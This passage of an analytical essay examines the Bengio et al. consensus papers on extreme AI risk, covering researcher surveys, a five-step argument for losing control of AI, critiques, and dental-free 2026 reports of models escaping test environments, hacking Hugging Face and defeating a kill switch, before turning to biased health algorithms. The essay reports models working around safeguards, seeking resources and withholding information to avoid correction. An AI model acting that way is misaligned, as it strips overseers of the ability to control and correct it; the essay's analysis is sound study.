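Abbeel's position counts against Brauner's comment. The TIME story that Brauner recommended in the same comment describes Abbeel as Covariant's co-founder, president and chief scientist. Dragan's job doesn't count against the comment because she started it later, and Darrell's company doesn't because he was not yet an author. Hadfield advised OpenAI until some point in 2023, perhaps while the group was drafting. The disclosure doesn't make clear whether Clune was already advising Google DeepMind that October.

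Brauner's statement is wrong if read literally, but defensible if he meant that no company took part as a company. All the authors gave a university or research institute as their main affiliation, and none ran a frontier AI laboratory, whereas the heads of three such laboratories had signed the extinction statement.

Some of these ties matter much more than others. The authors wanted the strictest rules to apply only to the few most powerful systems, so a robotics start-up or a maker of driver-assistance technology would have had little to gain or lose. OpenAI and Google DeepMind were direct targets, and an adviser to either company could have had reason to favour the rules or to oppose them. Critics of licensing argued at the time that it would help large companies by keeping out small ones. Bengio told TIME this was a "completely false argument" because only the developers of the largest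 models would carry the burden. The authors also call for legal liability, outside auditors with deep access to models, and a burden of proof that falls on developers, so the text doesn't look like a favour to anyone in the business.

### What surveys found

TIME reported that the recommendations closely matched the most popular policies in a May 2023 survey by Jonas Schuett and colleagues. They wrote to 92 people at AI companies, universities and civil society groups, and 51 replied. Respondents rated 50 statements about what the companies building the most advanced AI should do, and on average they agreed with every one. About 98 per cent agreed that companies should assess risks before releasing a model, test it for dangerous capabilities and let third parties audit it.

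A response rate of 55 per cent is high, but Schuett and his colleagues had picked people for their standing in a specialised field. TIME described the shared position as the consensus view "among AI policy researchers concerned by extreme risks", an important limit because it leaves out researchers without that concern. The match shows that Bengio and his co-authors expressed what that community wanted, but it isn't evidence of what AI researchers in general thought.

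Larger surveys come closer to that. Grace and colleagues published theirs in October 2025 but collected the answers between 5 and 24 October 2023. The first paper came out on the last of those days, so it can hardly have influenced the results. Brauner is one of the survey's two senior authors. A team at University College London surveyed a still larger group in the summer of 2024, and *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) analyses the answers. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports the most recent study, of 272 specialists in late 2025.

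| Survey | Respondents | On social harms | On severe outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues | 2,778 AI researchers, October 2023 | More than half saw reason for substantial or extreme concern about misinformation, authoritarian control and inequality | Depending on the question, 38–51% gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction |
| O'Donovan and colleagues | 4,260 AI researchers, June–July 2024 | Named as the single greatest worry: misinformation 8.8%, jobs 7.1%, bias 4.5% | Named as the single greatest worry: alignment and control 4.0%, existential risk 3.4% |
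| Saeri and colleagues | 272 AI experts, late 2025 | Average chance of catastrophe by 2030: concentration of power 18.0%, false information 12.8% | Average chance of catastrophe by 2030: dangerous capabilities 21.5%, weapons and cyberattacks 21.0% |

The figures look contradictory mainly because the questions differ. Grace and colleagues asked for probabilities. In one version, they asked how likely AI was to end up "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 1,321 people who got this version gave a median of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2 per cent, so a minority must have given very high numbers. In the survey as a whole, 68 per cent of respondents thought that good outcomes from human-level AI were more likely than bad ones, though nearly half of these optimists still gave at least a 5 per cent chance to extremely bad ones.

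O'Donovan and colleagues think this kind of question makes the results less valuable. They argue that it treats researchers as having privileged knowledge of the future and hides how uncertain and varied their views are. They also point out that AI Impacts, the organisation behind the survey, focuses on existential risk. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* quotes Margaret Mitchell's complaint about the sample. The survey went to people who had published at six leading AI research venues, none of them devoted to ethics, and Mitchell said that ethics research has its own top venues. She had been invited to take part but ignored the invitation, as she generally does when strangers ask her to do work.

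AI Impacts' *FAQ* gives a fairly strong reply to the suspicion that worried people were overrepresented in the survey. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", the organisers paid people to take part, and 15 per cent of those contacted did so. Respondents who had given little or no thought to the effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave extinction a median probability of 5 per cent. This makes it unlikely that activists produced the result, but many of the answers came from people who had barely considered the question. The 5 per cent is therefore better evidence that researchers don't rule out extinction than of how likely it is.

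In the London survey, researchers answered the open-ended question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" O'Donovan and colleagues stress that only about 3 per cent wrote about existential risk, and they treat this as a corrective to the public debate. But only 4.5 per cent were most worried about bias, and that doesn't mean researchers dismiss bias. Even the largest category, malicious use, drew only 10.6 per cent. The answers on existential risk, alignment and control, superintelligent or sentient systems, and human disempowerment add up to at most 10.4 per cent, or slightly less if some answers fell under more than one heading. A researcher could give extinction a 5 per cent chance and still name fake news as the greatest worry, because fake news is already a problem.

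The response rate was also low. O'Donovan and colleagues invited 99,516 people and report a response rate of 7.6 per cent, which counts everyone who started the questionnaire. The analysis covers only 4,260 people, about 4 per cent of those invited. The main lesson is that researchers "do not speak with one voice", in the words of an earlier report on the same answers, the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Visions, values, voices* (2025).

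Saeri and colleagues instead ran a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and then revise their own over several rounds. The method is meant to bring participants closer to agreement, but when they chose their three greatest concerns from 24 risks, no risk got more than 26.8 per cent. The researchers described the result as "dispersion rather than consensus". Participants agreed more on who should act. For most risks, they gave the main responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments and other rule-makers, the same groups that the 2023 and 2024 papers mainly address.

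The probabilities in that study are strikingly high, but it defines "catastrophic" broadly. More than a million deaths would count, and so would losses of more than 100 billion dollars, which false information might cause through a financial panic without killing anyone. Forecasting tournaments with a far stricter definition, such as 800 million deaths, produced estimates between 0.01 and 0.35 per cent for 2030. So the study can't show that experts expect extreme risks in the 2024 paper's sense. It is better evidence for the wide range of risks in the 2023 paper, because participants rated social harms, malicious use and dangerous AI capabilities as similarly severe. The five risks with the highest average severity all scored between 3.44 and 3.49 on a five-point scale.

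The surveys support some of what the 25 authors wrote. Grace and colleagues found broad agreement that research on reducing AI risks deserves higher priority. Most researchers take social harms seriously, and a large minority think an outcome as bad as extinction has at least a one-in-ten chance. But the surveys don't show that most researchers expect to lose control of AI. If the 25 authors meant to represent the field, the surveys give little support for spending three quarters of a passage about risks on loss of control. The authors may be right to worry more than their colleagues do. Most of the answers date from 2023 and 2024, and opinions may have shifted as AI has advanced.

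### A proposal to build consensus

Bommasani's position paper starts from the premise that AI researchers have no established process for working out what they agree on. Scientists produce a lot of evidence, and the International AI Safety Report brings it together. He sees a "complete void" at the next stage, where experts would turn that evidence into a common position governments could use.

He wants NeurIPS, one of the main annual conferences on machine learning, to fill it. Scientists have to see a consensus process as legitimate, which means that the participants are experts and other experts can easily join. More than 16,000 people from many countries and branches of AI attended the 2024 conference in person, and those who don't attend could take part through its online reviewing system. The process also has to be credible to outsiders, and NeurIPS has the reputation for that.

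Bommasani considers the alternatives weaker. The teams behind the International AI Safety Report already have months of work synthesising the evidence, and government summits are too political. At Bletchley in 2023, US Vice President Kamala Harris wanted to address "the full spectrum of AI risk", while her successor, J.D. Vance, told the Paris summit in 2025 that he had not come to talk about AI safety. Papers by a few dozen authors, including the one in *Science*, can't replace a process open to the whole field.

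He proposes modest first steps. NeurIPS could appoint a standing working group, try a special track for policy papers for one year, or hold debates at the conference and survey opinion before and after. He suggests starting with technical questions that delay lawmakers, such as which tests of AI models are reliable enough to write into law, and whether the amount of computing power used in training is a good way to decide which models to regulate. A Biden-era executive order set that threshold at 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and researchers still disagree on whether such thresholds make sense.

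Bommasani expects some colleagues to object that a scientific conference should stay out of policy, and others that AI researchers are too divided to agree on anything. He answers that climate scientists were also bitterly divided at first, and that people who disagree about which risks come first can still agree on better ways to measure them. Conflicts of interest are a harder problem, because NeurIPS depends heavily on the AI industry for funding and many attendees work in it. Bommasani thinks rules can contain these conflicts, as they do in peer review. That may be too hopeful, because a reviewer can pass a competitor's paper to someone else, but half the field may have a stake in where a regulatory threshold falls.

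Critics of the IPCC have argued that the search for agreement leads its authors to concentrate on expected outcomes and play down extreme ones, and Bommasani accepts that AI experts disagree most about extreme risks. Under the proposal, NeurIPS might therefore produce solid agreement on how to test a model for bias or hacking skill but none on whether people could lose control of AI. Readers of the *Science* paper have to judge its argument about loss of control for themselves.

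## The argument that people could lose control of AI

Bengio and colleagues spread their argument about loss of control over several paragraphs and never set it out as a list. It comes down to five premises:

1. AI systems that outperform people across many critical domains may arrive within this decade or the next.
2. Developers are making AI autonomous, so that it can act in the world and pursue goals.
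3. Training can give such systems goals that nobody intended.
4. As a means to those goals, the systems could gain resources and influence, and resist correction.
5. If they do this skilfully enough, people may be unable to intervene.

If all five premises hold, people could irreversibly lose control of AI, and the authors think this could end in human extinction. The third premise is unnecessary if someone deliberately gives a system a harmful goal. The authors also describe how people could lose control by handing it over voluntarily, which requires only the first two premises.

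The argument does not include probabilities for its five steps. If a reader gives each step a 50 per cent chance, given the steps before it, the whole chain has a probability of about 3 per cent. At 80 per cent for each step, the figure is about 33 per cent. Readers who differ this much on each step therefore differ about tenfold on the whole chain.

### Capable and autonomous systems

The authors support the first premise mainly by extending trends. The 2024 manuscript of *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* added figures: each year, spending on training the leading models was tripling, chips were becoming 1.4 times more cost-effective, and training algorithms were becoming 2.5 times more efficient. Together, these trends would make the largest training runs about ten times more powerful every year. This estimate is rough, and the figure for algorithms comes from a study of computer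 vision, whose results may not apply to language models. The authors also see no fundamental reason for progress to stop at human level. Software can already beat people at strategy games and at predicting how proteins fold, and anyone with enough computers can run millions of copies of it.

A common objection is that AI does well at tasks with a clear score and much worse at other tasks. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, describe a "growing chasm" between the two. They have begun testing whether AI agents can do open-ended research on AI itself, and expert reviewers rejected the agents' papers. These are first results on one kind of work, and the three researchers plan to repeat the tests with newer models. They also expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, so they don't dispute the argument's first premise as much as critics did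 in 2023.

The gap is also less reassuring for loss of control than for most subjects. Hacking is one of the tasks with a clear score, because an attempt to break into a computer either works or fails. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model was its first to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. Few human specialists could do that. Bengio and his co-authors had named hacking, social manipulation and strategic planning as critical domains. Their forecast has largely come true for hacking, years before the end of the period they gave. Manipulation and planning are harder to score, so AI's progress in them is harder to judge.

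The second premise was still a prediction in 2023, when *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress* said that AI systems had "limited autonomy" and that companies were working to change this. By late 2026 AI agents were in wide use, and developers were training models to work on one task for long stretches. Developers could choose to build AI without this autonomy. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes an alternative called Scientist AI, which would explain the world to people without acting in it. The proposal doesn't refute the premise, because companies have continued to build agents.

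### Rewards as incomplete contracts

The 2023 paper said little about how a well-meaning developer could end up with a system that has the wrong goal. It said that nobody knew how to align AI reliably with complex values, and that the danger was greatest if companies skimped on testing to get ahead of competitors. The 2024 paper identified two faults in training itself, which can occur even when developers aren't rushing.

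One problem is that the reward "usually fails to fully capture the intended objectives". In reinforcement learning, a designer writes a rule that gives the system points for certain results, and training strengthens whatever behaviour earns the most points. OpenAI once trained a system on a boat-racing video game. The designers wanted it to win races but rewarded it for the game's points, so it learned to circle targets that earned points and never finished the course.

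The citation for this claim is to a law and economics paper, *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018), which compares a reward to a contract. Dylan Hadfield-Menell was then a computer scientist at Berkeley, and Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, later co-wrote both consensus papers. Ideally, an employer or buyer would have what economists call a complete contingent contract, which fixes what the other side receives for every action in every possible situation. If such a contract existed, the action that pays best would always be the one the employer wants.

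Real contracts have gaps. For example, a farmer may agree to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200, but the agreement doesn't cover a hurricane that destroys the crop or peas that arrive rotten. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield collect the reasons for such gaps and find that most of them have a counterpart in AI. The table lists four of these reasons.

| Reason for the gap | In a contract | In a reward |
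|---|---|---|
| Nobody can think of everything | The parties never discuss a hurricane | The designer overlooks an obstacle, and the system damages it |
| Every extra detail costs effort | The lawyers stop drafting | The engineers stop coding for rare cases |
| Some things are hard to specify or check | A court couldn't verify that a term was met | No known training technique can achieve the goal |
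| Better information will come later | The parties plan to renegotiate | The designers plan to revise the reward |

They conclude that a badly specified reward is "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable". If so, more careful design would reduce these failures but could not eliminate them. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) applies the same reasoning to language models. A complete contract for a chatbot would have to specify the right reward for every possible pair of prompt and answer.

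Economists studying incomplete contracts have learned that a school that pays teachers by their pupils' test scores gets more test preparation and less of what the tests can't measure, such as creative problem-solving. A fixed salary may work better. Similarly, the designer of a self-driving car may have to weaken the reward for speed, which is easy to measure, so that it doesn't outweigh the reward for letting other drivers merge.

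Incomplete contracts work well between people because courts and customs fill the gaps, and people can work out in advance how they would do so. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield take the case of a robot that learns to carry boxes across an empty room. Someone later puts a vase in its path, and the robot knocks it over because its reward doesn't cover vases. A human worker whose contract didn't cover vases either would walk around it, knowing that she might otherwise have to pay for it, lose her job or feel ashamed. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think that any robust solution for AI will need something similar, rather than a fixed list of human norms, which would be as impossible to complete as the contract. If the boxes hold urgent medical supplies, for example, the worker should perhaps break the vase.

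An AI system can have information about a norm and still break it. The examples of the boat and the robot are weaker now, because they come from a time when systems had information only about their reward. Today's language models are trained on a lot of text about things like vases, and would advise against breaking one. But training adjusts what a model does, and if breaking a norm scores better than keeping it, training will favour breaking it.

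The 2018 paper also supports only part of the argument. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield distinguish "weakly strategic" systems, whose rewards merely differ from what people want, from "strongly strategic" ones, which might manipulate people or rewrite their own rewards. They call their ideas about strongly strategic AI more speculative, because nobody knows whether or how such systems will develop. The comparison with contracts therefore supports the third premise well but leaves the fourth open.

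### When the training data leave something out

The other fault is that training data never cover every situation the system will meet, so even a designer who writes a perfect reward can get the wrong result.

The standard example is CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of each level, dodges enemies and picks up a coin. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), which David Krueger co-wrote before he worked on the consensus papers, describes a system trained on levels where the coin was always at the far right. The reward was correct, because the system earned it by reaching the coin. In the test, the researchers moved the coin to random places, and the system generally ran past it to the end of the level. "Get the coin" and "go right" had produced the same behaviour during training, so the training data did not distinguish between the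 two goals.

The researchers counted this separately from a failure of skill, in which the character dies or gets stuck. The trained system still dodged enemies and crossed the level competently, but it headed for the wrong place. The example matters for control because a system that stays competent in a new situation while pursuing a wrong goal can do much more damage than one that breaks down.

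A later paper, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), repeated the experiment and found that scattering the coin over the last fifth of each level during training taught the system to find it anywhere. The first study had found the same trend, and even its worst-trained systems picked up the coin somewhat more often than a system that ignored it would have. More varied training therefore helps a lot, which is the best objection to treating CoinRun as a warning.

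The researchers knew to move the coin and could see at once that the system missed it. But a company that trains a general-purpose agent doesn't know which of the many regularities in its data the agent has learned, and may find out only after release. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* points out that both faults can also occur together, when a designer specifies the goal imperfectly and the system then generalises badly from it.

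### From a wrong goal to a loss of control

A system with a wrong goal can be harmless, like the one that runs past a coin. The fourth premise is needed to explain how a wrong goal could become dangerous. It rests on the fact that some means are useful for almost any goal. Whatever a system is pursuing, it will usually get further with money, access to computers and people's trust, and it won't get far if somebody switches it off. A system that plans well enough could therefore seek these resources and try to stay switched on, even if nobody trained it to value either.

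Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe a mild version of this argument. If a robot predicts that its designers will rewrite its reward once they see how it behaves, it scores higher on its current reward by withholding information from them. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also mention a possible solution, which goes back to Hadfield-Menell's work with three of the consensus authors, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell. If designers make a system uncertain about what people want, it has a reason to accept human correction as useful evidence. They add that other researchers who studied the problem were not optimistic about very powerful systems.

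The argument assumes that an AI would have long-term goals, since gathering money and influence is useful only to a system that plans far ahead. A wrong goal may be much simpler, such as "go right". There was also little evidence in 2023 that AI would behave as the argument predicts. That year's version of the paper described failures such as feigned obedience as having appeared "only in theoretical models". The version from seven months later has "only in theory or lab experiments" instead.

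AI agents may resist control even without long-range ambitions, because companies train them to keep working when they meet an obstacle. That obstacle could be a missing file or a safeguard. Unless training teaches agents to distinguish the two very reliably, a persistent agent will sometimes work around a safeguard to finish an ordinary task. This version of the premise is more plausible for current systems than the one about power-seeking.

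The fifth premise is harder to assess because of its wording. The paper says that people would find it hard to intervene if AI systems used such strategies "with sufficient skill". This is almost true by definition, since skill that didn't make intervention difficult wouldn't be sufficient, and the paper doesn't say how much skill it would take. People own the machines that AI runs on and can cut off their electricity, and a system that escaped would need a lot of computing power. The paper points out that computer worms have long spread and avoided detection despite people's control over the machines. But a frontier model is much larger than a worm, and someone would probably notice the cost of running it.

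Defenders can use AI too. OpenAI's 2026 policy proposal, *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, describes the present as a "defender's window", a brief period in which AI helps defenders more than attackers. The consensus argument already addressed this. It predicts that AI will eventually get past human-made defences, and that people can rely on AI-based ones only after learning to make AI safe. This is a fair reply for the long run, since AI that can't be trusted can't provide a reliable defence. In the short run, people can use weaker and better-understood systems to watch stronger ones, and the premise depends on how long that keeps working.

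### Handing over control without a plot

The second route to losing control doesn't require AI to scheme. As AI becomes faster and cheaper than human workers, a company that pays people to check every AI decision will have higher costs than a rival that doesn't, and an army that waits for a human to approve each step may lose to one that doesn't wait. Companies, governments and militaries may therefore have to cut the checks or fall behind, and AI would gradually take over critical roles. The 2023 version of the paper states that AI "may not need to plot for influence if it is freely handed over". The 2024 version changes "may not" to "will not". Most of the other edits to this part of the argument made it more cautious, so this change apparently reflects greater confidence in the second route.

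Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield borrow a distinction from economics that fits this argument well. Formal authority is the right to decide, and real authority is the ability to get one's choice carried out in practice, which requires knowing enough to choose. Without anyone taking power from them, a hospital board or a general may lose the information and staff needed to overrule an AI system sensibly, yet long keep the right to do so.

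Bengio and his co-authors spend only about 70 words on the possibility that people could lose control of AI systems by handing over critical roles to them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, develops this idea into a full theory. It argues that current trends and ordinary incentives could cost people their influence over the systems that run society, without a hostile AI or a single leap in capabilities. The two accounts agree about the mechanism but differ slightly about what people lose. Bengio and his co-authors are concerned with control of AI systems, while Kulveit and his colleagues are concerned with influence over society, which people could lose even if every AI system did what its owner asked. For example, a company with a perfectly obedient AI could still have to dismiss its human staff to survive. Better training would therefore not be enough to prevent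 this loss.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes one such path. AI becomes capable and spreads, and people lose the jobs they lived on and eventually can't afford basic necessities. Because this would result from many separate decisions, society at large would have to do much of the work of preventing it. This path assumes that governments don't step in. They could tax the profits from AI and pay everyone an income, though people would then depend on a state that no longer needed their labour.

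Even some people who take catastrophic risk seriously criticize the gradual accounts. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) examines two of these accounts, including the one by Kulveit and his colleagues, and finds that both assume AI progress continues without interruption while people gradually lose power. This is a strong assumption, because building AI requires chip factories, power stations and investment, and a society in serious disorder may not be able to sustain all three. People who are losing their jobs could also vote to slow AI development while voting still has an effect.

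The dilemma itself may also be weaker than the authors thought. Organisations can lose ground to competitors through expensive mistakes as well as expensive checks, and some laws require a human decision whatever it costs. The best-developed objection to the whole argument concerns how fast organisations actually give up checking, which is mostly an empirical question.

### AI as normal technology

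The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made that objection in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They treat AI as a tool that people adopt slowly, like earlier general-purpose technologies, and reject the view that it is like a separate species. They found that in fields where mistakes can cost lives, organisations still mostly use simple statistical models and almost never modern ones. Adoption in these fields lags decades behind invention, largely for safety reasons. They cite a sepsis-prediction tool that looked accurate in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms.

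In his slides on the same argument, *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan expects AI's transformative effects to unfold "over decades". On catastrophic risks, he thinks "we have work to do but we're on track". By contrast, Bengio and his co-authors wrote in 2023 that society was "not on track" to handle the risks well.

If Narayanan and Kapoor are right about adoption, the handover route becomes much slower, and people have time to notice and correct mistakes. But the sepsis tool also supports the other side, because hospitals adopted it and found out how bad it was only by using it on patients. Slow adoption is also more typical of institutions than of the people in them. A doctor can ask a general-purpose chatbot about a patient without waiting for the hospital's approval.

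*AI is not normal technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, accepts that they are probably closer to right than wrong about whether the labour market will be unrecognisable by 2035, but disputes whether that is the right test. It describes biological weapons as the most concrete catastrophic risk, and judges some of their essay's predictions about forecasting and persuasion to be already false or soon to be. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, also published a reply, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*.

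By November 2026 the objection had changed. In *The missing quadrant*, Kapoor and two colleagues announced a new research organisation and placed it between two extremes they reject. One is the belief that superintelligence will overcome every obstacle, which they attribute to many AI company leaders and some of the industry's fiercest critics. The other is the view that existing institutions are fixed and technology should fit around them. Kapoor and his colleagues call AI transformative and take seriously the prospect that it will automate AI research, but they still expect human and organisational change to set the pace. For example, AI may speed up drug discovery, but patients won't get new drugs any sooner unless clinical trials also become faster.

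This position is closer to that of Bengio and his co-authors than the 2025 essay was, and the remaining disagreement is mostly about where to put the effort. Kapoor and his colleagues think alignment is only one defence among many, and that resilience, society's ability to absorb and recover from harm, is the most neglected. Narayanan and Kapoor had already argued for resilience in *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention?*, also for the Knight Institute, where they warned about the drawbacks of emergency powers over what companies may release. They also discussed why governments have been reluctant to invest in resilience. That reluctance is a difficulty for their view, because governments have yet to build the defence they rely on most.

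Their argument is much stronger against the handover route than against the first route. Bottlenecks slow AI where its use depends on hospitals, courts or regulators, but a system that breaks into a computer doesn't have to wait for them.

### Agents and escapes in 2026

In 2023 the argument was about systems that nobody had built yet, but by 2026 developers had some experience to report. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, published on 20 July 2026, described the limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks. The model's persistence let it solve hard problems, but also gave it more opportunities to do things nobody wanted. Staff saw new kinds of failure that the tests before deployment had missed, and the company paused access to the model. This fits the modest version of the fourth premise, in which a system gets round safeguards because it is good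 at getting round obstacles.

A more serious incident involved Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills and had reduced their safeguards to see the full extent of the risk. The models escaped the environment meant to isolate them and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and of Hugging Face's systems. According to OpenAI, nobody had instructed them to target Hugging Face. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), an article on the website of US congressman Ted Lieu, reports that models from Anthropic and Meta were also involved in security incidents. Meta's model hacked a third party's system after an outside testing company misconfigured the test and gave the model access to the internet.

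OpenAI slowed its AI training in August. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, it announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models it meant to release. It kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, connected the decision to a model that had escaped its test environment. ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026) connected it to an attack that AI had carried out by itself.

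Another escape followed within weeks, on 20 September, when a research model gained limited internet access from a restricted training environment. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported that the company's kill switch had failed. Campbell's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (2026) reported that the company decided in October to train such models without any internet access. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described the company's new arrangements on 18 November, including a central system that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. The company now also has its strongest models test the containment continually.

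These incidents are good evidence for the second premise and part of the fourth, because capable agents at more than one company crossed boundaries that their developers had set. They also answer the objection that modern models are safe because they have read so much about human norms, since a model that can break into another company's systems has certainly read that doing so is wrong.

The evidence on goals is weaker. OpenAI had given the models in the Hugging Face incident a hacking test and fewer safeguards than usual. They may simply have pursued the test further than anyone intended, much as the boat kept circling its targets. That would be a wrong goal of the kind the authors described, but not a plan to gain power or escape correction. An ordinary human mistake played a large part in Meta's case.

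OpenAI stopped its training runs, changed its safeguards and started again, so none of this amounts to an irreversible loss of control. For the loss to be irreversible, a system would have to keep running somewhere its developer couldn't reach, or people would have to depend on it too heavily to switch it off. The failed kill switch should worry a sceptic most, because a safeguard built for this purpose didn't work when the company needed it. Engineers can find and repair this sort of fault, provided they survive the first failure.

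The public record depends on what companies notice and choose to disclose. OpenAI's tests had missed the failures it reported in July, so there may be others that nobody has caught. The known incidents caused limited damage, and each made the next somewhat easier to prevent. But the argument that people could lose control of AI is about more capable systems, with which a company might not get a second attempt.

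Slow adoption didn't prevent the incidents at OpenAI, because they happened during tests and training, before any hospital or bank had to decide whether to use the models. The pauses, however, are weak evidence against the handover route. A leading company gave up time in a race because its safeguards weren't good enough, although competition was supposed to make that very difficult. But the August and September pauses lasted two weeks or less, and while OpenAI held back its largest planned run for longer, it continued smaller-scale training. A company can probably do that without losing its place. No company has yet had to decide whether to stop for a year while a rival carried on.

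## The claim that present and future harms share causes and remedies

The manuscript of *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, by Bengio and his co-authors, argues that misinformation and discrimination are already evident and that society must address them while it prepares for new dangers. "This is not a question of either/or", it states in a short paragraph on the subject. Present and emerging risks "often share similar mechanisms, patterns, and solutions", so work on governance and safety can help with several of them at once. The paragraph answers the objection that warnings about loss of control draw attention away from the people whom AI harms today. Someone can raise this objection and still accept that people might lose control of AI.

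The paragraph's two references are an essay that Brauner and Chan wrote for *Time* in August 2023 and *Existing Policy Proposals Targeting Present and Future Harms*, a one-page Center for AI Safety note from June of that year. Both come from people involved in the extinction statement, though that doesn't make the argument wrong. The center had published the statement a few days or weeks before the note, and Brauner and Chan had volunteered to help construct it and collect signatures. Brauner then became a lead author of the paper that cites his essay. The essay defends the statement, while the note describes three existing policy proposals and argues that they would address both present and future harms.

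The claim that present and future harms share causes and remedies answers the charge of distraction only if three things are true. The harms must have common causes. They must also have common remedies, which doesn't follow from having common causes. Smoking, for example, causes both lung cancer and heart disease, but doctors treat the two differently. Finally, where the remedies differ, work on one kind of harm must not take much attention or money from work on the other. The papers state the first two conditions but leave the third, which matters most to their critics, unstated.

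Brauner and Chan trace AI harms to two root causes. One is that nobody knows how to design AI systems that reliably behave as intended. The other is competition combined with weak accountability, which rewards organisations for deploying systems before checking them. Their example of the first is an American health algorithm that discriminated against Black patients. Their examples of the second are Microsoft's rushed release of its Bing chatbot, which threatened and insulted users, and a Dutch tax authority that wrongly accused tens of thousands of families of fraud. They expect the same causes to produce far worse results once AI systems can plan and persuade better than people. They concede that work on current harms sometimes differs from work on extinction, and they ask the people doing each to cooperate rather than merge their efforts.

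The essay covers each case in only a few sentences. The detailed records support the comparison well for the health algorithm but much less well for the Dutch scandal.

### A health algorithm with the wrong target

American hospitals and insurers run programmes that give patients with complicated illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. Because these programmes are expensive, many hospitals and insurers use software to choose the patients. By industry estimates, such tools are applied to about 200 million people a year. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, studied one of the most widely used. They had access that outside researchers rarely get to a commercial algorithm's inputs and predictions, along with the later medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients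 at a large academic hospital.

The algorithm used a year of insurance claims to give each patient a risk score. The hospital automatically put forward everyone above the 97th percentile and asked doctors to consider everyone above the 55th. The algorithm did not use race, but Black patients at the 97th percentile had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses, compared with 3.8 for White patients with the same score. The researchers simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until the two groups were equally ill at the margin. This raised the Black share of those put forward from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

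The fault lay in what the developer chose to predict. The programme was for people with great health needs, but the software predicted how much each patient would cost. Its predictions were accurate, and about equally so for Black and White patients. However, the health system spent roughly $1,800 a year less on a Black patient than on a White patient with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and his colleagues suggest several reasons, including distrust of the health system, discrimination by the people working in it, and poverty, which makes it harder to get to a doctor. Any algorithm that predicted costs accurately would have reproduced that gap, so better predictions of cost would not have made the software fairer.

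This is the same fault as in the boat-racing game, where points stood in for winning. Cost looked like a sensible stand-in, though, because the programmes were partly meant to save money and the Society of Actuaries had compared ten leading algorithms by how well they predicted costs. Relying on it was a design error, but customers and the profession had encouraged that error by using cost as their own measure of quality.

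Human oversight, which both the center and Brauner and Chan recommend, corrected very little of the algorithm's error. Doctors had a say in who joined, and 19.2 per cent of the patients who did were Black. If the hospital had picked patients at random from those with similar scores, the figure would have been 18.3 per cent, and the difference could be due to chance. If it had picked the patients with the worst predicted health at each score, the figure would have been 26.9 per cent. The doctors were reviewing a list that the algorithm had already sorted by the wrong measure.

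Outside scrutiny, followed by a change of target, did help. After finishing their analysis, the researchers contacted the developer, which repeated it on nearly 3.7 million patients. In that data, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The two teams then changed the prediction target from cost to a mixture of health and cost, keeping the same inputs and training method, and the excess fell by 84 per cent, to 7,758. This work depended on the hospital sharing its data and the developer agreeing to act.

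### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Netherlands pays parents a childcare allowance, and for years the tax authority treated many of them as criminals. Bouwmeester (2023), in *System failure in the digital welfare state*, puts the number of people wrongly treated as deliberate frauds at an estimated 26,000, and describes the policy as based on a risk-detection algorithm. The authority considered dual nationality a risk factor, according to DutchNews' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024). DutchNews' *Childcare benefit victims criticise slow pace of redress* (2024) describes a couple who had to repay €1,500 a month, more than the mother earned. Their fines grew from €30,000 to €170,000, and the authorities took their two young daughters into care. Courts removed 3,104 children from affected families, though it is unclear from that figure how many they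 would have removed anyway.

Brauner and Chan present this as a harm done by AI. Two parliamentary inquiries found a much larger failure, in which software was one part. In the Dutch House of Representatives' *Unprecedented injustice* (2020), a committee of MPs examined three practices:

- Under the "all or nothing" approach, a parent who had made an error could have to repay the whole allowance and not just the disputed part.
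- Under the "80-20" approach, officials acted against whole groups of parents at once and accepted the risk of pursuing law-abiding ones.
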